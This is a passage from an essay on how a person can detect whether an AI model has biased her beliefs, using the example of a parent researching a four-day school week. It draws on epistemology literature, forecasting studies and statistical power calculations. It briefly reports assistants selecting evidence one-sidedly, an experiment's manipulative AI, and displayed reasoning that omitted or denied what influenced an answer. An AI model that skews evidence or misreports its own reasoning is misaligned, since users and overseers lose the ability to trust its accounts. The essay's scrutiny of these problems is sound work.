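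She could make this correction because she knew from the email how each version chose its studies. Vavova accepts that people often won't have such information, and that they generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. Her principle therefore requires them to revise only as far as they can.

The parent may also have some reason to worry, but not enough to change her mind, for example if she reads that a different assistant favored one side on a different question. Yarandi (2023) calls such situations "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. In these cases, learning about the influence doesn't justify giving up the belief, but it gives the person a practical reason to act on the worry. The parent could keep her view for now and look for the missing studies before the school board votes.

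### What she has to set aside

The reason for doubt has to be independent, and philosophers have found it hard to define what that means. David Christensen has defended the requirement in several papers, including *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). In one of his examples, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend can't argue that the other must have made a mistake because the share is $43. She has to set aside her own calculation and consider other evidence, such as how often each of them gets such sums right.

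A single calculation is easy to set aside, but it is harder to say what the parent should set aside. If she sets aside only her conclusion and keeps the six studies, she will conclude from them again that the short week does harm. This check is circular because it relies on the choice of studies, which she has reason to doubt.

If she sets aside the studies too, she can still do the calculation above using the company's email, her general idea of how research works and her memory of having been undecided. But suppose she has used the assistant every day for three years, and learned from it what makes a study careful, which newspapers to trust and who on the school board understands education. If she sets aside everything it influenced, she may have very little left to judge with.

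Vavova considers an extreme version, in which all of Cohen's beliefs rest on the one that is in doubt. He would have to set aside everything he believes, and would have nothing left to use in assessing whether he is mistaken, so her principle doesn't tell him to revise. She thinks this is correct, because evidence counts as evidence only against a background of beliefs we take for granted.

But this has the awkward consequence that the parent has something to correct if an assistant biased one of her beliefs, yet no duty to revise if it shaped all her standards. Vavova could answer that her principle doesn't imply that such a person is right, because it doesn't cover error on that scale. That answer is consistent, but it gives no guidance to the person who most needs help.

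Hardly anyone is in that position. The parent learned to read, count and judge her son's moods without an AI. She can also check her beliefs one at a time. For example, she could use a statistics textbook to test what the assistant taught her about good studies, and use the corrected standard to judge the six studies it cited. This works only if the textbook doesn't share the assistant's bias, so it would be safer to ask a librarian for one than to ask the assistant.

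The parent may find it hard to escape the assistant's influence even though nothing prevents her. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) discusses Claire, a woman raised to believe that white people are superior, who could in principle learn that science doesn't support this. AI could make that harder by targeting her with propaganda, helping to surround her with people who agree with her, or offering her correlations in place of causes. Coeckelbergh compares this with nudging, which steers people's choices without removing any options. If the parent's assistant tells her that pupils in four-day districts score lower, she may not think to ask whether those districts were already poorer.

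### Depending on people who know more

The sceptical argument may also rest on an ideal of independence that nobody meets. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argues that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think somebody else has good reasons for it. He gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. If experts have to rely on one another, a layperson who insists on judging everything for herself is less rational than one who defers.

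Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* reaches a similar conclusion from experience. The blogger read several rival theories of ancient history, and each seemed practically proven. They couldn't all be right, so he decided that his own judgement was worthless in that field and accepted what professors of archaeology believe. The parent could likewise be convinced by whichever six studies she reads, and might do better to rely on someone who knows the whole literature.

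The parent still has to decide whom to rely on. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. She could ask her assistant for all five, but then she would be relying on the source she was trying to check.

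The experts' arguments lose the most value when a single model writes both sides. Goldman doesn't expect a novice to check technical claims, but she may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other has no reply. If two people are really arguing, this is some evidence of which one to trust. If a model wrote both sides, a weak reply may only mean that the model wrote it badly.

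Agreement helps only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If two such advisers agree and their errors are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 16, and a parent who was undecided should become 94 per cent sure. If the second would have repeated whatever the first said, the ratio stays at 4 and she should be only 80 per cent sure. Two assistants that learned from similar text, or that fetched the same web page, fall somewhere between these two cases, and she can't tell where.

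If the assistant names a professor of education, the parent can check the university's website to confirm that the professor exists and what she studies. But the assistant still chose which professor to name, and checking credentials doesn't protect the parent if that choice was biased. The assistant itself has no professional licence, and the nearest equivalent is a published test of it by someone other than its developer.

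Interests are a less reliable guide to bias in an AI than in a person. The parent may know from the news who owns the assistant and how the company makes money, but a model's lean doesn't always follow its developer's interests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, leaned slightly against Google on the question about the AI bubble.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. The parent can check an assistant's predictions the same way, as long as she keeps the record herself and doesn't ask the assistant how often it has been right. But such a record will mostly cover questions that events settle quickly, so an assistant that correctly predicts the school board's vote could still choose badly which education studies to use.

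### Replacing her reasons or adding to them

Even if the parent has a good adviser, she has to decide what to do with her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski (2012) defends *preemptionism*, the view that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers applying this view to AI but argues for a *total evidence* view, on which the parent would weigh the AI's output as one more reason alongside her own.

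The main argument for replacement is accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions of some kind, the parent is right on 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42 per cent of questions, and the assistant will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. If she always follows the assistant, she will be right 90 per cent of the time. If she keeps her own answer in half the disagreements, that falls to 75 per cent.

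But she loses accuracy only because she gives her own opinion too much weight. The assistant's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9 and hers has a ratio of 1.5. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the assistant's answer are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. When they agree, the odds are 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. If she weighs the two correctly, she reaches the assistant's answer every time, so she is right as often as someone who simply defers, and she has a better idea of how sure to be. The best argument for simply deferring is that, in practice, people may not weigh the two so carefully.

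Lange's objections to replacement concern what happens when the AI is wrong. A good record can make the AI seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The AI can also shape what they see in ways that make its faults harder to notice. Someone who gives up her own reasons and accepts an unexplained verdict has nothing left to check it against. Lange adds that AI systems don't show hesitation or accessible reasoning. That is less true of current assistants, many of which display some reasoning. In the giraffe bet, however, the displayed reasoning often denied or left out what had influenced the estimate.

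Under Lange's proposal, a user withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which somebody has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she defers. That makes the proposal closer to replacement than its name suggests, at least for an AI that qualifies as an authority. Lange thinks few current systems do, though some medical imaging systems come close. A general assistant that nobody has tested on education research would fail the first condition, so the parent shouldn't defer to it on the four-day week.

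The total evidence view also assumes that she has reasons of her own. Suppose that in March the assistant convinced her that tired pupils learn little on long days. In May it tells her that the four-day week does harm, and she takes the fit with what she already thought as further support. If both claims come from the same bias, she has counted one source twice. In the example above, she would multiply 9 by 9, get odds of 81 to 1, and be 99 per cent sure when she should be 90 per cent sure.

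### When the belief itself comes from the AI

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how a person can rely on an AI to form, maintain or revise a belief that guides what she does. They call this *belief offloading*, building on the idea of *cognitive offloading*, which means using something external to save mental effort, such as a computer to store passwords. To count as belief offloading, she must adopt the belief partly because of the AI's output and then reason or act on it, and the belief must persist and guide her in later situations.

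The parent meets the first condition when she accepts the assistant's claim about the short week, the second when she signs a petition against it, and the third if she is still arguing against it a year later. She can meet all three while feeling that she made up her own mind, because the first condition concerns what caused her belief, not whether she knows the cause. Guingrich and colleagues first say that all three conditions are necessary, but later allow that the early stages may count as offloading, so it is probably best to treat offloading as a matter of degree.

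They contrast offloading with delegation, in which a person asks the AI to do the research but decides for herself. This distinction is less secure than it sounds, because even if the parent asks for the arguments on both sides and intends to decide for herself, she can decide only on what the assistant gives her. If it gave her six studies on one side and none on the other, she would have delegated only the research but still ended up with the assistant's conclusion.

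Their distinction between basic and non-basic offloading is more useful. In non-basic offloading, a person takes a belief from the AI and then uses it to form others. For instance, she may accept its view of which news sources are reliable and then believe what those sources report. The later beliefs didn't come directly from the AI, so she could easily mistake them for independent confirmation. In this way, one piece of advice could also affect much of what she would otherwise use to check the assistant.

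The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often offloading happens. Its three conditions would also fit what a student learns from a good teacher, so they can help the parent see where a belief came from, but not whether she should give it up.

### Reasons she can restate

A more promising distinction is between influence that gives the parent reasons and influence that bypasses her reasoning. If the assistant convinced her by describing a study, she can explain the study to her neighbour, look it up, and become less confident if its author withdraws it. If she became more confident because the assistant wrote "the studies show" instead of "the studies suggest", or because it praised her for asking, she has nothing comparable to explain or look up. She can therefore ask herself why she believes the short week does harm, and whether she would still believe it if all her reasons turned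 out to be false. If she would, she may believe it because of something other than those reasons.

This exercise is limited because people are often wrong about why they believe things. She also can't use it to detect a biased selection of sound reasons, because all six studies would hold up if she checked them.

It helps more if she writes out the whole argument. "Six studies found harm, so the short week probably does harm" depends on the unstated premise that the six fairly represent the research. Once she writes that premise down, she can see that only the assistant's answer supports it, and that she would have to look outside the answer to find out whether it is true.

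### An assistant that asks questions

An AI could also help her find such gaps by asking questions instead of giving conclusions. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes assistants modelled on Socrates, or on a good philosophy tutor. He argues that a question can change a person's view through her own judgement, wherever the question came from. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor asks whether a person knows the time if she reads it from a stopped watch that happens to be right. Most people decide that she doesn't, even though her belief is true and justified. They give up the definition because of their own judgement about the case, so the new view is theirs even though the tutor prompted it.

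Koralus wants people to reach views that would survive an appropriate range of questions. He doesn't think they must look for every possible question, since that would leave them unable to decide anything, but he thinks they should respond to the ones that come up. The parent's view that the six studies settle the matter would probably not survive the question of how many other studies there are.

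The choice of questions can also be biased. An assistant might ask her who will look after her son on the fifth day, whether he concentrates well late in the afternoon, and what happens to children who rely on school meals. These are all fair questions, but they all raise possible drawbacks of the short week. Because she would answer them herself, she might trust the resulting view more than one the assistant had given her.

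Koralus recognises that asking questions doesn't guarantee autonomy. He describes a food-delivery app that asks a hurried customer whether she has seen what is most popular today, which may lead her to choose out of fear of missing out. He says a tutor's own views will guide which questions the student explores, and a novice often can't tell what those views are. He presents the novice's difficulty as evidence that the tutor isn't trying to convert anyone. But it is a disadvantage for a parent trying to tell which way an assistant leans, because one that openly argued against the short week would at least have shown her.

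His remedy is to take the questions from communities that study a subject, whose members often agree on what to ask even when they disagree about the answers. Users would control their own systems and choose which communities' questions to adopt. A shared list would be easier to inspect than one assistant's choices, though users might still pick communities that ask only comfortable questions.

The idea needs testing. Koralus cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues as an early sign that it is feasible. In that experiment, conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But the AI presented evidence to persuade people, so the result doesn't show that Socratic questioning would work or make people more independent.

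A developer could start by having the assistant ask the parent, before she settles on a view, whether she knows how many studies exist and how it chose the ones it showed her. This question suits almost any topic and favours neither side. The assistant might answer it wrongly, but if it said that only six studies exist, a librarian could check that against a register.

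## What tests could she run instead of trusting how it feels?

The parent's sense that she made up her own mind is harder to check than an assistant's claim that only six studies exist, which a librarian can check. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence, because her "mind is active". Requarth admits that he judges himself the same way. He thinks people should ask what evidence they have tracked that could reveal an influence.

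One experiment he cites shows why the feeling is a poor guide. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices, and the prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

### Why she can't ask an earlier self

A language model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself that never saw a particular fact. To run the same test, the parent would need a copy of herself who had spent the same evening thinking about the four-day week but hadn't read the assistant's answer. The difference between their views would be the answer's influence.

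Imagining what she would have thought without hearing from the AI doesn't work well. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias showing that people who have learned something misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when told to guard against this. They conclude that nobody can establish bias from a single human decision.

She therefore has to compare herself with something else, such as an old note, a neighbour or her own views on other topics. Each comparison helps with only some of the three failures: missing the bias in an answer, missing a change in her view, and being wrong about what caused that change.

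### A dated note

She can best catch a change in her view by writing the view down before she asks the assistant. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) gives an idea of how much she would miss without that note. Wolfe and Williams asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and picked 128 with firm views. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided text about spanking. Those whose text contradicted their view moved 1.79 points towards the other side on a nine-point scale. But they also remembered their original answer as 1.35 points closer to that side than it had been, so comparing their memory with their current opinion would have revealed only about a quarter of the change. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same fraction.

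Some of that movement was probably the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, but students whose text agreed with them moved much less. Students who did better on questions about the text's content were no better at recalling what they used to think.

The parent's note should have a date, a number for how sure she is, and her reasons. It should also list the questions she thinks matter because, as Requarth points out, someone can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still come away thinking about different problems. If her questions in March were about reading scores, childcare and teachers' hours, and in May they are all about reading scores, her focus has narrowed even if her number is the same.

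Her reasons also help a little in finding what changed her view. She can mark which ones are new and where she met them, though she may have picked up a new reason afterwards to justify a change that had already happened. Writing a view down can also make a person stick to it, so the note may reduce the influence it is meant to measure.

### When the assistant keeps the notes

If her assistant has a memory, she might let it keep the record, but then the system whose influence she wants to check would control the evidence. Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* makes the related point that a system with a lasting memory selects and organises what it reflects back to the user.

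Some philosophers see a use for such a memory. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, proposed a moral adviser trained on a user's own past and present data. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, wants a personal AI adviser to reason with the user and confront her with gaps between her stated values, the values she aspires to and how she behaves. The adviser would have to decide whether a new opinion is growth or a lapse, and so whether to follow her present values or hold her to earlier ones. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

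Matthieu Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that the two sides of such a conversation have unequal power. In a passage Lang later quoted, Queloz imagines the adviser pointing out that the user "felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and that her present view is an outlier. The adviser might be wrong, but she could hardly remember as many of those occasions as it does.

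Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts this description and thinks the evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told her the same thing, or she found the same pattern in her own journals, she should take it seriously too.

The comparison with a journal works only if she can read the whole record. The adviser's 132 occasions might come from 150 conversations or from 1,000, and if the adviser chose which to mention, she is in the same position as someone listening to the advocate who reads out only the studies that help him. A single fault in the adviser's memory could also affect all 132 entries, whereas thirty friends are unlikely to share one mistake. And if the adviser influenced her on those occasions, it is citing opinions it helped to form.

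Lang tries to prevent outside interference by letting the adviser take in information only from the user, but he concedes that verifying a company's compliance would be hard. He also supports Queloz's call for the public to be able to contest the rules such advisers follow, though he has some reservations about how far democratic control should go. Their debate is mainly about values, but the same objections apply to a record of factual beliefs. The parent could keep her own copy in a notebook and ask the assistant for dated, word-for-word statements instead of a summary. If the assistant's record for March differed from hers, she could then rely on the notebook.

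### Change is not bias

Even a perfect before-and-after record shows only that her view changed, which also happens when people learn. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In one version, participants' average belief fell by about 10 points from 82.5. Versions that let the AI use evidence and argument worked far better than one that made it persuade without them. Notes from these participants would show a large change, but if the AI's facts were accurate and fairly chosen, the change was an improvement.

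The parent also couldn't tell from a change in her confidence whether the answer was fair. If she started undecided, she would be 69 per cent sure of harm after a fair account of all ten studies, and 88 per cent sure after taking the seven outside the paywall at face value. Her notes would record a rise of 19 points in the first case and 38 in the second, and she would feel better informed in both. If her confidence didn't change, that wouldn't prove the answer was fair either.

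The 19-point gap between 69 and 88 is the effect of the bias. Comparing the two accounts, rather than one account with none, cancels out what she would have learned from either. So to isolate a lean, she has to compare systems that lean differently. She still can't tell from the comparison which system is fair. If one assistant leaves people ten points higher than another, the first may lean up, the second may lean down, or both may lean a little.

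She also can't make this comparison properly by reading both answers on the same topic, because she would read the second with the first in mind. But she can compare the content of the two answers.

### Asking for both sides

The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) recommends giving different jobs to different models or conversations. One develops an argument, another challenges it, and a third checks the claims against a fixed set of criteria and the original sources. The checker should start without seeing the first one's reasoning. This helps people notice bias they would otherwise miss in an answer. If the parent asks one system to argue that the short week does harm and another to argue that it doesn't, the first should find the six studies that reported harm and the second should find the other four.

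She should count the studies rather than going by how convincing each side sounds, since two systems told to disagree may write equally confident cases whatever the evidence. She could ask each system to list every study it can find, with each study's result, and then remove the duplicates. A checker that examines only the cited studies won't find any that both systems left out.

The Scholarly Kitchen also suggests asking a question before revealing which answer she prefers, then revealing it and seeing whether the analysis changes. Another suggestion is to ask the same question in her usual account and in a temporary one. This is the closest she can get to consulting a blinded copy, though the copy is of the assistant, not of her. The comparison can reveal only bias that depends on information the assistant has about her, and she would have to ask the question a few times in each account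 because answers vary by chance.

### When the second opinion shares the error

Using another company's model helps less than she might expect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together exactly. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove that bias.

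If *k* advisers have errors of similar size with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent advisers would:

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models (3 ÷ 2.54). Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1.3. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, within the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

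The figure of 1.2 is probably too pessimistic. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than you would expect from their overall scores, even if nothing else connects them. Spiro's models are also old by now.

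Whatever the reason for a shared error, though, the parent can't detect it from two assistants' agreement. She learns more when they disagree. If one finds seven studies and the other finds ten, at least one count is wrong.

### Reading something the AI didn't choose

If three of the four no-harm studies are behind a paywall, every assistant she tries may miss them, so sources that no AI picked for her are a better test. If a librarian finds her a register of all ten studies and she reads three at random, the chance that all three found harm is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or one in six. So if an assistant told her that every study found harm, she has a five in six chance of finding at least one that contradicts it.

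She has to pick the three at random, because choosing titles that look interesting would bring her own views back in. For the same reason, she shouldn't ask the assistant to choose. This test addresses only the bias in the answer, but it also gives her some of the missing evidence, which none of the other tests so far does reliably.

### A neighbour or a coin

To find out whether the assistant caused a change, she needs to know what would have happened without it. She could compare herself with a similar parent who didn't use an AI, but people differ too much for one comparison to be useful. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the starting beliefs of people in the ordinary chat group had a standard deviation of about 21 points out of 100. Two people picked at random from that group would typically be about 23 points apart before either had talked to an AI. Parents who avoid AI may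 also differ from those who use it, and a neighbour she chose for the comparison may have heard the assistant's arguments from her.

She could instead compare how her own views change with and without the assistant. She would list topics she plans to look into, write down her view on each, and flip a coin for each one. If it lands heads, she asks the assistant about the topic, and if tails, she spends the same amount of time reading about it elsewhere. Then she writes down her view again. Without the coin, she would probably ask the assistant about the topics she was least sure of, and her views on those might have changed most anyway.

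This test addresses the third failure, being wrong about the cause, but it measures only the assistant's average effect and can't explain any single change in her views. It also can't separate the effect of the assistant's bias from the effect of learning from it. To do that, she would have to use the coin to choose between two assistants that lean differently.

She would also need to decide in advance which direction of change to count. If the assistant pushed her left on one topic and right on the next, the two shifts would cancel out. Researchers avoid this problem because they know which way they told the AI to argue. She could count shifts towards one political party, for example, or towards whatever would benefit the assistant's developer.

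### How many topics she would need

A person's views wander for all sorts of reasons, so a small number of topics could easily show a shift by luck or hide a real one. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance level, which means that the test misses a real effect of that size one time in five and gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. If *d* is the average shift and *s* is the standard deviation of the shifts, the number of topics required to tell the shift from zero is roughly

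[(1.96 + 0.84) × *s* ÷ *d*]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

In Smith and colleagues' study, a manipulative AI shifted people who saw no warning labels by 15.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25. To detect a shift of that size, she would need (2.8 × 25 ÷ 15.3)², or about 21 topics. Unwarned people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments shifted by 8.4 points on average, which would take about 70 topics to detect. These numbers are only illustrations, because the standard deviation of 25 describes how much people differed from one another, and one person's shifts across topics might vary more or less.

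They also assume that her views would not have changed without the AI. The coin test doesn't need that assumption, but it takes four times as many topics in total because it has to estimate two averages instead of one.

| Average shift | AI topics, if her views would otherwise stay still | AI and non-AI topics together |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3 points | 21 | 84 |
| 8.4 points | 70 | 280 |
| 2 points | 1,230 | 4,900 |

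At one topic a week, 84 topics would take more than a year and a half, and 280 would take more than five years. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The larger shifts come from systems told to persuade or manipulate, and if an ordinary assistant's lean moved her by two points, the test would take 94 years at the same pace.

With a single topic, she would have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting even the 15.3-point shift, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. So if she tries this for a month and finds nothing, she has learned very little.

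Researchers can have the same difficulty. Spiro also examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but once Spiro allowed for movement towards the correct answers, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. Making that allowance is the right way to separate learning from influence when the answers are known. But the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the size it found, so it can't rule one out. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the study's own figures imply about 1,300.

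### What a company or an auditor could do

A large study can easily detect a lean too small for one person to find in a lifetime. To detect a two-point shift, a developer could randomly assign 2,450 users to each of two groups, withhold a feature such as memory or web search from one group, and ask both the same questions about their views. The spread between people is the right one to use here. Smith and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, giving their warning interface to 238 people and withholding it from 250.

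Withholding a whole feature from one group measures all of its effects, including what people learn from it. To isolate the effect of the lean, the developer would give everyone the feature and vary only its balance, for instance by using a program that balances the sources for one group but not the other. The company should get users' consent, since it would be recording their opinions and giving some of them answers it suspects are worse.

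The developer might also prefer not to look, or not to publish what it finds. An outside auditor can compare the system's answers to matched questions without the developer's cooperation. Measuring the effect on people takes participants, but the cost isn't prohibitive. At the rate Smith and colleagues paid, $14 an hour for a half-hour session, 4,900 participants would cost about $34,000 before fees. An auditor can't easily randomise what real users see over several months without the developer's help.

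The parent still couldn't learn from a group result whether the assistant had shifted her own view. An average shift of two points could mean that everyone moved by two, or that one person in ten moved by twenty and the rest didn't move. Auditors could report separate results for people who started undecided, or who use an assistant every day, but they would need several thousand people in each group.
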